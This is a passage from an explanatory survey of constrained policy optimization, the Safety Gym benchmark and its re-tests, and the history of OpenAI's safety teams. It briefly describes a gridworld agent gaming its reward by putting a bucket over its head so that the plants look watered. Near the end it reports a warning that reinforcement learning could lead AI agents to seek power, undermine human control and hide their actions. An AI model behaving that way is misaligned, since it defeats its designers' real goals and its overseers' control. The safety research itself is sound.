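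An $\epsilon_C$ of 0.1 isn't especially pessimistic, since it means that even in the worst state, the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost by no more than a tenth of one unsafe step. The change could easily be larger for a robot at the top of a staircase. Reducing the excess from 140 to 1 would require a $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller, and learning would be correspondingly slow. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$, which makes the bound even looser. On the two tasks with a limit of 10, $\epsilon_C$ would have to be below 0.002 to keep the excess under 10.

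The result has some theoretical value. The excess goes to zero as the trust region shrinks, and it doesn't accumulate, because every update measures the cost again and compares it with the same $d$. In a training run of 1,000 updates, the last policy has the same bound as the first, as long as each update has a solution. But at ordinary settings, the formula doesn't give a useful numerical assurance about a particular robot.

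Achiam and colleagues describe CPO's guarantee inconsistently. In the abstract, they promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but in their discussion of earlier work, they write that CPO "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". The second claim is true only of the cautious update that keeps the error terms, and they never ran that update.

CPO's bound applies to the exact solution of the trust-region problem, but the implementation linearises that problem and estimates everything from samples. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend the bound to another kind of constraint and note that both versions leave out the error from estimating advantages and costs. Their analysis of recovery steps gives a weaker guarantee, because it only bounds how far the cost can rise above that of the current policy, which may already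 be well over the limit.

Even a policy that always satisfies the constraint could have accidents, because the constraint limits only the expected cost. One experimental task has a limit of 0.2 bombs per episode and uses about 200 episodes per update. Ignoring discounting, a policy at that limit would hit about 40 bombs before each update.

### Predicting failures

To compensate for the approximations, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by *cost shaping*. The agent is subject to a limit on an inflated cost,

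$$c_t^{+} = c_t + \alpha\,P(\text{unsafe state within the next } T \text{ steps}),$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1. The added term is never negative, so any policy that keeps the inflated cost within the limit also keeps the real cost within it. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units estimates the probability, and the program retrains it at each update on what happened in the latest batch.

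The extra cost also signals danger to the agent earlier. Suppose a robot is in a safe state but has a 40% chance of crossing a boundary within 20 steps. Its real cost is 0 until it crosses, but its inflated cost is already 0.4. This spreads the signal over the states leading up to an accident, which helps when accidents are rare.

The margin depends on the network's accuracy. If the network outputs a probability of zero in a state that it hasn't yet learned is dangerous, there is no margin there. The network also has to learn from unsafe states that the agent has entered. Cost shaping therefore helps in practice but doesn't strengthen the theorem.

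### Circles, apples and bombs

The experiments trained simulated robots on two tasks. In *Circle*, the robot earns reward for moving fast around a large circle, but it incurs a cost of 1 at every step outside a much narrower strip. For the four-legged robot, called the ant, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 units either side of the centre. The strip has no walls, so only the cost discourages the robot from leaving it. In *Gather*, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it touches and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The ant also loses 10 from its reward if it falls over.

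The simplest robot is a point that moves in a plane and has two controls. The ant has eight and the humanoid has ten. Achiam and colleagues tested every combination except the humanoid on Gather:

| Task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Steps per update | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant, Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid, Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
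| Point, Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with TRPO and with a Lagrangian method, which was given the same trust-region steps for a fair comparison. TRPO's best policies broke the limits, which confirmed that the constraints mattered. CPO brought the cost close to the limit on all five tasks, and almost exactly to the limit on the two tasks with the point robot.

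The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it or overcorrected during training. On Circle, the ant stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply before the penalty could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty of 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could substantially reduce its reward. Achiam and colleagues also doubted that a high initial penalty would be enough in general, since it may have fallen by the time the agent discovers a new and dangerous skill. CPO is less exposed to this problem because it recalculates its multiplier at every update, although the change must still show up in its data.

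Fixed penalties did badly. On Circle with the ant, they trained TRPO with penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost. At 1, the ant ran for reward and accumulated enormous costs. At 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. The robot with two routes switched between extremes in much the same way. (The 2017 paper adds the penalty term to the reward where it should subtract it. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, corrects the sign.)

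CPO's compliance with the limit didn't depend heavily on the failure predictor. In a separate comparison that measured the ant's real cost, CPO nearly respected the limit without the predictor and came closer with it. The main learning curves, however, show the inflated cost on every task except Gather with the point robot, where episodes were too short for the predictor to be useful. The curves show how well CPO controlled the cost it was limiting, but they are less direct evidence of how often the robots were unsafe.

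CPO also required some tuning. Its cost advantages come from an estimator with a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight to give to costs far in the future. With the setting at 1, CPO greatly overestimated the cost gradient for the ant and the humanoid and took unsafe steps. For example, suppose the policy in the two-parameter example is 0.05 above its limit, and CPO estimates $b = (2,0)$ when the true value is $(1,0)$. CPO calculates that a step of −0.025 in the first parameter is enough, but the policy needs a step of −0.05, so it remains over the limit. Achiam and colleagues tried three values and chose 0.5, which they used for all the algorithms, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

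A later experiment suggests that CPO has more trouble when unsafe events are rare. Tangri and Calliess gave each episode a cost of 1 if its total harm exceeded a set level and 0 otherwise, and required the average cost to be at most 0.02. CPO is meant to handle this kind of limit on expected cost. Over the second half of training, its average was 0.030 for an ant with a limited battery, 0.060 for a point robot avoiding hazards and 0.041 on a small frozen lake. Of the 30 runs on each task, none met the limit on the first two tasks and 7% did on the third.

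They attribute this to noise in the estimate of the cost gradient. If 2% of episodes go wrong, the other 98% contribute almost nothing to that estimate. On all three tasks, their own method exceeded the harm level less often than CPO but also earned less reward. They were promoting an alternative to CPO, and they used undiscounted costs, for which CPO's theoretical bound is infinite. Whether CPO was "near" its limit depends on the measure. The point robot was only four percentage points over, but it had three times as many bad episodes as the limit allowed.

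The 2017 experiments support a narrower conclusion than the theory might suggest. On five simulated tasks, CPO held its measured cost closer to the limit during training than one Lagrangian method did, but that method was tried with only two learning rates for the penalty. In his thesis, Achiam still claimed that CPO generally did better in these experiments, but he called the story "complicated" and said a better benchmark was needed. On that benchmark, Safety Gym, Lagrangian methods enforced the limits more reliably than CPO.

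## What did Safety Gym test, and what did it find?

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 so that researchers could compare safe reinforcement learning methods under the same conditions. In OpenAI's tests, two Lagrangian methods kept costs close to the limit, though they often gave up most of the reward to do so. CPO earned more reward but usually exceeded the limit. Other researchers later tested the same algorithms and found a smaller and less consistent difference.

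### What existed before

Ray and colleagues complained that every paper on safe exploration used its own tasks and its own way of measuring safety, which made the methods hard to compare. The 2017 paper on CPO, for example, judged algorithms by their learning curves, while other researchers counted every visit to an unsafe state.

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) was the nearest thing to a shared test. It presented worlds of at most 10 by 10 cells that illustrate eight safety problems. In each world, the agent receives a reward, while a *performance function* hidden from the agent scores what the designers really want. In one world, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. It can get the maximum reward by putting a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered, but the performance function counts only the plants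 that really are watered.

Only one of the eight problems is safe exploration. In it, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island to reach a goal. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water, and it should never touch the water, even while learning. Leike and colleagues took two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, neither of which had a built-in way to respect a constraint, and trained them on the worlds for a million steps each. Neither agent could solve them satisfactorily.

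AI Safety Gridworlds deliberately used simple worlds and argued that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small grid is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated. But safe behavior on a grid is much weaker evidence that an algorithm will be safe elsewhere, because a robot on the grid chooses among four moves, whereas a real robot has to control several motors at once.

### The case for constraints

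Ray and colleagues also wanted researchers to adopt constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements, regardless of the algorithm used to meet them. They gave two arguments for this besides their criticism of fixed penalties.

One argument for constraints is that they directly express what safety means in engineering practice, which is keeping a system away from hazards. Standards such as NASA's safety requirements are written in those terms.

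The other concerns *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which also keeps safety separate from performance but has no standard equivalent of a cost limit. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further makes no useful difference, and that the limit marks this point. Their argument is convincing for a motor's temperature, but less so for collisions with people, where fewer is always better.

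The designer still has to define the cost and choose the limit, and could get either one wrong. Safety Gym provides the costs but no limit, because Ray and colleagues consider the limit the designer's decision.

### Robots, tasks and obstacles

Safety Gym has three robots. *Point* moves in a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. *Car* has two wheels with separate motors, so it must coordinate them even to drive straight. *Doggo* has four legs with three controls each, and has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

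Each robot can attempt three tasks, at two levels of difficulty:

| Task | What earns reward | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of places | Hazards | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Pressing whichever button is lit | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | Pushing a box to a series of places | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars |

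This makes 18 environments with constraints. Another nine, at level 0, have no unsafe objects, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. The robots also earn small rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the goal.

The five kinds of unsafe object are difficult in different ways:

- *Hazards* are circles on the ground. They don't physically stop the robot, so only the cost discourages it from driving through them.
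- *Vases* are small blocks that the robot must not touch or move.
- *Pillars* are fixed obstacles.
- *Buttons* are unsafe to press except for the one that is currently the goal.
- *Gremlins* move around quickly, so the robot has to stay out of their path.

The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one safe route and has to use its sensors to find a new one. This is easier than it would be in reality because, by default, each sensor detects only one kind of object. The robot never has to work out whether something ahead is a vase or a pillar.

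In the benchmark tests, each step has a cost of at most 1, so the total cost measures how long the robot is unsafe, not how many accidents it has or how severe they are. A robot that takes 30 steps to cross a hazard has a total cost of 30, while one that knocks into ten vases for a single step each has a total cost of 10. If the robot touches a vase while standing in a hazard, the cost for that step is still 1.

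### Three measurements

Ray and colleagues measured the average return and average cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training.

They set a cost limit of 25, and every episode lasted 1,000 steps. A policy exactly at the limit is therefore unsafe 2.5% of the time. If the average episode over the whole of training meets the limit, the cost rate is at most

$$\frac{25}{1{,}000} = 0.025 .$$

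This target allows many unsafe steps. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run at the target rate could include 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million, so a run could include 2.5 million.

Ray and colleagues admit that their choice of cost rate is "potentially controversial". They could instead have added up only the costs above the limit, as theorists do when they measure strong regret. But strong regret would be zero both for an agent with a cost of 24 in every episode and for one with a cost of 1, since neither exceeds the limit, although the first is unsafe 24 times as often. The cost rate shows this difference and, unlike a total, also allows a rough comparison between runs of different lengths.

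The cost rate has the same weakness as weak regret, because safe episodes offset unsafe ones. An agent that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has a cost rate of 0.025, the same as an agent with a cost of 25 in every episode. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that a long run can mask a bad start. For example, an agent could have a cost of 100, four times the limit, in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 10 in each of the next 9,000. Its cost rate would be 0.019, which is within the target.

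The cost rate also fits awkwardly with their argument about saturation. Between two agents that meet the limit and earn the same return, they prefer the one with the lower cost rate. If costs below the limit made no useful difference, they would often have no reason to prefer it.

### The results

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested five algorithms: PPO and TRPO, which ignore costs; Lagrangian versions of both; and CPO. Because scores differed widely between tasks, it divided each algorithm's score by PPO's on the same task before averaging. For violations, it divided the amount by which an algorithm's cost exceeded the limit by PPO's excess. For example, if the limit is 25 and PPO ends with a cost of 125 and another algorithm with 30, the excesses are 100 and 5, so the second algorithm's violation is 0.05. A cost below the limit counts as a violation of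 zero.

These are the averages over all 18 constrained environments:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of PPO's constraint violation but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its return. CPO kept 78% of the return but removed only about 40% of the violation. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, which put the Lagrangian methods clearly ahead. OpenAI described this as "overturning a previous result in the field".

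The rule is strict. It ranks a robot that does nothing above one that completes its task with a cost of 26. This matters for Doggo, as the results for each robot show:

| Robot | Algorithm | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Point | CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.373 | 0.004 |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.374 | 0.022 |
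| Car | CPO | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Doggo | CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 |

With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods met the limit almost exactly but earned practically no reward. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO did learn to walk and complete tasks, so the difficulty was learning to walk under a constraint, not controlling the robot. CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO and earned about half as much reward.

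The results for Point were more encouraging, as TRPO-Lagrangian kept more than half of PPO's return while nearly eliminating the violation. But across all three robots, its return fell from 0.509 at level 1 to 0.153 in the crowded level 2 environments.

### Why did CPO do worse than in 2017?

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO kept costs closer to the limit than a Lagrangian method did. Achiam also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, so bias against CPO probably doesn't explain the reversal. The two sets of experiments differed in several ways.

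Safety Gym's randomly cluttered environments were harder than the earlier tasks, which had simple layouts such as a strip of safe ground. Ray and colleagues conclude that approximation errors kept CPO from meeting the limit in nearly every Safety Gym environment. But they note that the Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations and still more or less enforced the limit.

The difference could arise because CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so it never corrects a persistent error. Suppose each update produces a cost 5 higher than CPO predicts. If CPO aims for 25, it gets 30 every time. A Lagrangian method would keep raising its penalty as long as the measured cost stayed at 30, whatever caused the error. Engineers use integral control to correct persistent errors in the same way.

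CPO also had less data for each update than in 2017. Point and Car collected 30 episodes (30,000 steps) at a time, while the 2017 experiments used at least about 50 episodes, and thousands on some tasks. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50, the average over 30 episodes is typically off by about 9, which is large when the limit is 25. Over 200 episodes, the error would be about 3.5. This noise affects Lagrangian methods too, but they change the penalty gradually, so one unusual batch has less influence.

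Ray and colleagues also left out CPO's failure predictor. The omission probably made some difference, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because CPO had nearly respected the limit without the predictor in 2017. The neural networks were several times larger than before, with more than 65,000 weights between their two hidden layers alone.

It is harder to judge how well the algorithms were tuned. The Lagrangian method had received little tuning in 2017. In 2019, Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand and warned that the results don't show each one's best possible performance. They ran each algorithm only three times per environment, which is too few to trust small differences on a single task. CPO's failure is more convincing because it appeared in nearly all the environments.

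The two papers also emphasised different things. The main complaint about the Lagrangian method in 2017 was that its cost overshot during training. The cost rate doesn't show this if safer episodes compensate, so Lagrangian methods could have a lower cost rate and a safer final policy than CPO and still fluctuate more during training.

### Do later tests agree?

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at Peking University repeated the comparison with their own software. The connection between Safety Gym and its physics simulator had received no updates since 2021, so they replaced it. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them from shaking and added two more robots, an ant and a racing car. New tasks include driving in a circle between walls and running under a speed limit. In other additions, several agents control different parts of one body, cameras are the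 only sensors, or a pair of robot hands throws and catches a ball while keeping the finger joints within safe angles.

Their library of algorithms, SafePO, includes CPO and both Lagrangian methods. The figures below summarise their results on 20 navigation tasks, where robots move among obstacles or around a circle, and six velocity tasks, where the only constraint is a speed limit. The cost limit was again 25, and average costs are multiples of it:

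| Algorithm | Navigation tasks over the limit | Average cost in navigation | Average return in navigation (PPO = 1) | Velocity tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 of 20 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1 of 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 of 20 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 0 of 6 |

PPO-Lagrangian was again safer than CPO in navigation and again earned much less reward. But TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the lowest constraint violation in 2019, had nearly the same results as CPO. The choice between PPO and TRPO mattered more here than the choice between a Lagrangian method and CPO.

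Of the three, only CPO always met the limit on the velocity tasks, and all three earned similar returns. These tasks have no random obstacles, and Ji and colleagues report that costs fluctuate much more in navigation. This supports the idea that CPO struggles when costs vary a lot by chance. But random obstacles can't be the only problem. CPO also exceeded the limit with four of the five robots on the circle task, which resembles one where it had done well in 2017. And a multi-agent version of CPO exceeded the limit on four of the seven multi-agent velocity tasks reported, while the Lagrangian version never did.

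Ji and colleagues also confirmed the old complaint about Lagrangian methods. During training, PPO-Lagrangian spent more time than CPO both far above the limit and far below it. Adding a PID controller made large violations less common during training, but the final policies exceeded the limit on 11 of the 20 navigation tasks with the controller and on six without it.

CPO's poor results in 2019 may have been partly due to OpenAI's original code. Ji and colleagues ran that code and their own on four of the same navigation tasks. CPO's average cost was 2.8 times the limit with OpenAI's code and 1.5 times with theirs. The other two algorithms had higher costs with Ji and colleagues' code, rising from 0.92 to 1.09 times the limit for TRPO-Lagrangian and from 0.73 to 0.92 for PPO-Lagrangian. The three algorithms stayed in the same order, but the gap between CPO and the other two was much smaller.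 CPO's lower cost came with a lower return, which fell from 0.70 to 0.44.

Many of the same researchers built a larger library with dozens of algorithms. In *OmniSafe*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote that OpenAI had not maintained its own code since releasing it, and that the code depended on an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine learning toolkit. In their tests on eight navigation tasks with Point and Car, CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on all eight and averaged 40. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on five and averaged 33. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on six and averaged 29, but three of its violations were smaller than 2. PPO-Lagrangian's costs varied widely between runs. On one button task, the mean was 55.5 and the standard deviation was about 90.

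The Peking results therefore support the 2019 ranking in navigation, but show a smaller difference between the methods. They don't support the claim that Lagrangian methods reliably enforce limits. The two libraries also share many authors, so their results are not fully independent.

### Other benchmarks and current use

Safety Gym became one of the most popular benchmarks in the field, according to the 2022 survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*. The survey also lists Bullet Safety Gym, a variant that has more robots and tasks and uses a different physics simulator.

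Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) at the University of Toronto built *safe-control-gym* to suit control engineers as well. It uses simpler systems than Safety Gym: a cart that balances a pole, and a drone that moves either up and down or within a vertical plane. Users can set a constraint that must hold at every step, instead of a limit on total cost, and can add disturbances such as wind. The program can also give the algorithm equations for how the system moves, which control methods need and Safety Gym doesn't provide.

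One controller started from a model that used these equations with badly wrong parameters, and improved it with experience. It reached its best performance with about a tenth or less of the data that ordinary reinforcement learning needed. On the pole-balancing task, it also needed far fewer training examples to reduce its violations than PPO with a safety layer, which corrects unsafe actions. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the advantage in data to the initial model. They didn't include CPO or any Lagrangian method, so their results neither support nor contradict that ranking.

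In 2026, researchers still often test algorithms by having robots avoid obstacles, as Tangri and Calliess do in their work on CPO. All these benchmarks run in simulation, where accidents do no damage. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real safety-critical systems and suggest trying the trained policies on physical robots next.

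## Who made CPO and Safety Gym, and what did OpenAI do next?

Constrained Policy Optimization came from the University of California, Berkeley, and Safety Gym came from OpenAI two years later. Joshua Achiam worked on both. OpenAI later archived Safety Gym, and its safety research came to focus on language models and human feedback. The order of events is fairly clear, but the reasons for the change are mostly inferred.

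### A Berkeley paper

Achiam, then a doctoral student, was first author on the 2017 paper, which he wrote with David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel. All four listed Berkeley as their affiliation, and only Abbeel also listed OpenAI. In his thesis, Achiam calls Held and Tamar's guidance throughout the project invaluable.

Abbeel connects the paper to much of the earlier research. He had worked with Ng on helicopters that learned from a teacher's flights, and with Moldovan on rovers that must be able to get home. He also co-wrote TRPO, the trust-region method that CPO extends, and advised Achiam together with Shankar Sastry. Held, another co-author of the CPO paper, had also co-written a paper that year on safety in robotic manipulation. The CPO paper cites it as related work and notes that its assumptions limit where it can be applied.

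Achiam and colleagues acknowledge three sources of support. The Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology, a centre with money from the US National Science Foundation, supported Achiam. Berkeley Deep Drive, a university programme on AI for vehicles, and Siemens supported the project. Siemens had an obvious interest in the subject, since its researchers had published the 2008 work on safe exploration with a gas turbine, but Achiam and colleagues don't explain why the company contributed. They don't list OpenAI as a funder.

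### The Safe Exploration team

Achiam first joined OpenAI as a summer intern in 2017 and took a full-time job there that December, according to TechYes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* (2026), which relays live coverage of a court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He worked on safety research and remained a doctoral student until 2021.

He was soon working with Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In their first joint paper, which was not about safety, they worked with Harrison Edwards and Abbeel to study how a simulated robot could learn a set of distinct skills without any reward. They presented a first version at a workshop in 2017 and released a longer one in 2018.

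Safety Gym followed in November 2019. Alex Ray and Achiam contributed equally to the paper, Amodei was the third author, and all three listed OpenAI as their only affiliation. In its announcement, OpenAI thanked Christy Dennison, Ethan Knight and Adam Stooke for discussions, research and testing, and Mira Murati for supporting the project team. In his thesis, Achiam writes that he is proud of what he, Ray, Dennison, Knight and Stooke did together on "the Safe Exploration team at OpenAI", so the team had at least five members. Neither the announcement nor the thesis gives the team's start or end dates.

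OpenAI evidently expected the work to continue. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs in safe exploration, and it listed three things that the company wanted to do next:

- get better results on the existing Safety Gym tasks;
- study what happens when an agent has to carry its training over to a new task or to conditions that differ from it;
- combine constraints with rewards and costs that people express indirectly, for example through their preferences.

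OpenAI also hoped that developers would eventually measure a system's safety as routinely as its accuracy, and that governments might use such measurements in standards. Amanda Askell, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage contributed to this policy part of the announcement.

Some of the technical work continued. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel published their PID Lagrangian method in 2020 and tested it on Safety Gym. Achiam describes it as an attempt to combine the reliability of Lagrangian methods across many tasks with the quick reactions of CPO.

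### A course and a thesis

Many people who have never used CPO know Achiam's work through *Spinning Up in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the free online course he wrote at OpenAI in 2018. Its chapters *Part 1* and *Part 3* introduce returns and policy gradients. The course also has a reading list arranged by topic and short, independent programs that each implement one standard algorithm. Achiam wanted newcomers to become productive quickly. He included an essay on growing into a research role and later reprinted it as an appendix to his thesis.

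The thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has two halves. The first is about giving agents that rarely or never receive a reward something else to pursue, such as surprise. The second covers CPO, Safety Gym and the PID method in chronological order, including how tests on Safety Gym exposed the weaknesses of CPO, Achiam's own algorithm. Achiam credits Amodei with teaching him to discard broken ideas and accept what experiments reveal.

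In the epilogue, Achiam discusses what this research had failed to address. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers share a set of concepts and routines for safety. They distinguish a *loss*, harm that has happened, from a *hazard*, a condition likely to lead to one. They analyse hazards throughout the life of a system, and they treat safety as a property of the whole system, because accidents can come from the interaction of parts that each work correctly. In Achiam's experience, most AI safety researchers didn't know this material. Some had decided that the older methods of specification probably wouldn't apply to AI, because it is hard to specify what an AI should do. He thought this discarded useful ideas along with the unsuitable ones and would lead the field to reinvent a great deal.

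He also acknowledged that Safety Gym was "not useful" for judging a system meant for deployment, although it could show whether a learning procedure was well designed. Its hazards were crude versions of those in robotics, and other fields have different hazards.

One of his examples shows how his emphasis had moved. In 2019, Ray and colleagues listed question-answering systems that mislead people about medical emergencies among the dangers that made safe exploration important. Two years later, Achiam wrote that even the best constrained algorithm in the world wouldn't make such a system reliable if nobody had first assembled correct medical data and a way of scoring the answers. The algorithm was no longer the main thing missing. (A footnote credits GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, as co-author of the thesis's last paragraph.)

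### An archived benchmark

OpenAI no longer maintains Safety Gym. By June 2024, it had marked the code "Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)", and SourcePulse's *safety-gym by openai*, a directory entry from March 2026, still lists that status. The notice has no date or explanation. Active work had probably stopped much earlier, since the simulator had no updates after 2021. The installation instructions still refer to Ubuntu 16.04 and macOS Mojave, which were released in 2016 and 2018.

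Gym, OpenAI's general toolkit for reinforcement learning, had a similar history, so the pattern was not limited to safety research. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains Gym, wrote that OpenAI put few resources into it after the first release, that maintenance had stopped entirely by late 2020, and that OpenAI handed over control of the code in early 2021. New maintainers took over Gym, but Safety Gym's users had to wait for other researchers to write a replacement.

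### Human feedback was there first

OpenAI was already working on human feedback in 2017, the year CPO was published, so it did not turn to the idea after trying constraints and giving up on them. That year, Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for learning from human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program fitted a reward function to their choices. In 2018, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to supervise systems whose work is too difficult for one person to check.

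In 2019, Ray and colleagues on the Safety Gym team knew that their approach was less popular than learning from human data, which they called a "mainstream vector" of AI safety research. They also responded to the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour somewhere else. They argued that the two approaches fit together, because a program could learn both costs and rewards from people. OpenAI had listed this combination among its next steps.

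The company's attention was also moving to language models. In 2020 OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, whose 31 authors included Askell, Clark and Christopher Hesse, who had all helped with the Safety Gym announcement, and Amodei, who was listed last. OpenAI combined the two lines of work in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it presented in 2022. People ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to adjust the language model to score well on it. Ray and Christiano both co-authored the InstructGPT paper. Ray had tested PPO, among other algorithms, on Safety Gym, but InstructGPT had no separate cost signal with a limit.

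Amodei had already left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, and he is still its chief executive.

### Why did the direction change?

OpenAI's 2019 announcement describes its plans for Safety Gym, and the archive notice records that updates have ended. Neither document covers what happened in between, so any explanation of why the updates ended has to be inferred from circumstantial evidence.

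The project may have ended because it lost people. Amodei, the senior author of Safety Gym, left about a year after its release. Achiam finished his thesis a few months later, which completed his series of papers. Ray went on to work on language models. A team of about five would have trouble surviving that, but the dates alone can't show whether they moved on because the project was already ending.

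Language models probably mattered too. By 2020 OpenAI had a system that produced text for people to read. Its obvious failures, such as false or insulting answers, are easy for a person to recognise but hard to write down as a cost of 0 or 1, so human feedback is the more natural tool. This is an argument from hindsight, and OpenAI did not give it as a reason for dropping its benchmark.

The history of Gym suggests a duller explanation, that OpenAI tended to release research software and then stop maintaining it. It did this with Gym, its general toolkit, so it could have done the same with the specialised Safety Gym without any scientific objection to constraints. Achiam raises no such objection in his epilogue. In 2021 he still thought constraints were a workable way to make progress on safe exploration, and he complained that the field had built so little around them.

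### From safety research to chief futurist

OpenAI reorganised its safety work several more times (莊, *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*, in Chinese). In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

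Achiam's next prominent post was less technical. On 25 September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Achiam would lead a new *mission alignment* team. Murati, by then the chief technical officer, announced her departure the same day, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* notes. Achiam's team explained the company's mission to staff and the public and checked that internal operations were consistent with it, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, though the team's name sounds like technical research on making AI do what people intend.

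OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, moved its seven members elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist", to study how AI would change the world. Data Phoenix reports that OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. But 吕 (2026) writes in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the new post was nominal and that Achiam lost his power to review products before release. It is unclear how much power he lost, because the duties Data Phoenix lists don't include reviewing products.

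In the court case between Musk and Altman, Achiam testified that Musk had called him a jackass during an argument about AI safety. Colleagues including Amodei gave him a golden statue of a jackass, with an inscription encouraging him to keep being one for safety.

In July 2026, Achiam announced that he would leave OpenAI on the 24th, nine years after his internship there. He said he had no particular reason for leaving and had been considering it for a long time. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) also reports his view that he could work on AI safety from outside a leading laboratory. The Yicai report cites unnamed people in the industry who blame his departure on OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing and its growing commercial ambitions, though Achiam did not give that as his reason.

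Other safety staff left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. In a memo to staff about the reorganisation around Heidecke's departure, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The safety teams would therefore report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who would now oversee both research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports the memo, citing *Wired*.

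Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and returned in September 2026 as a member of its non-profit board and its Safety and Security Committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano warned that reinforcement learning could give AI agents an incentive to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they are doing.

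## How do later policy-gradient algorithms differ from CPO?

Most of CPO's successors address the same basic problem but compute each policy update differently. CPO needs second-order information about the policy, and a separate recovery step when no update within the trust region can meet the cost limit. Later algorithms split the update into two steps, solve for the policy before fitting a neural network to it, or move the limit into the loss function. A few change what the limit applies to. Their developers usually report better results than CPO's, though mostly on tasks and measures they chose themselves.

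### Improving first and correcting afterwards

Projection-based CPO, or PCPO, handles reward and cost one after the other. Yang and colleagues, from Princeton and Siemens, present it in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. The first step is an ordinary TRPO update, which ignores the cost. The second step moves to the closest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. In the notation of CPO's update, with gradients $g$ for reward and $b$ for cost, and $e$ the current excess over the limit, the two steps are

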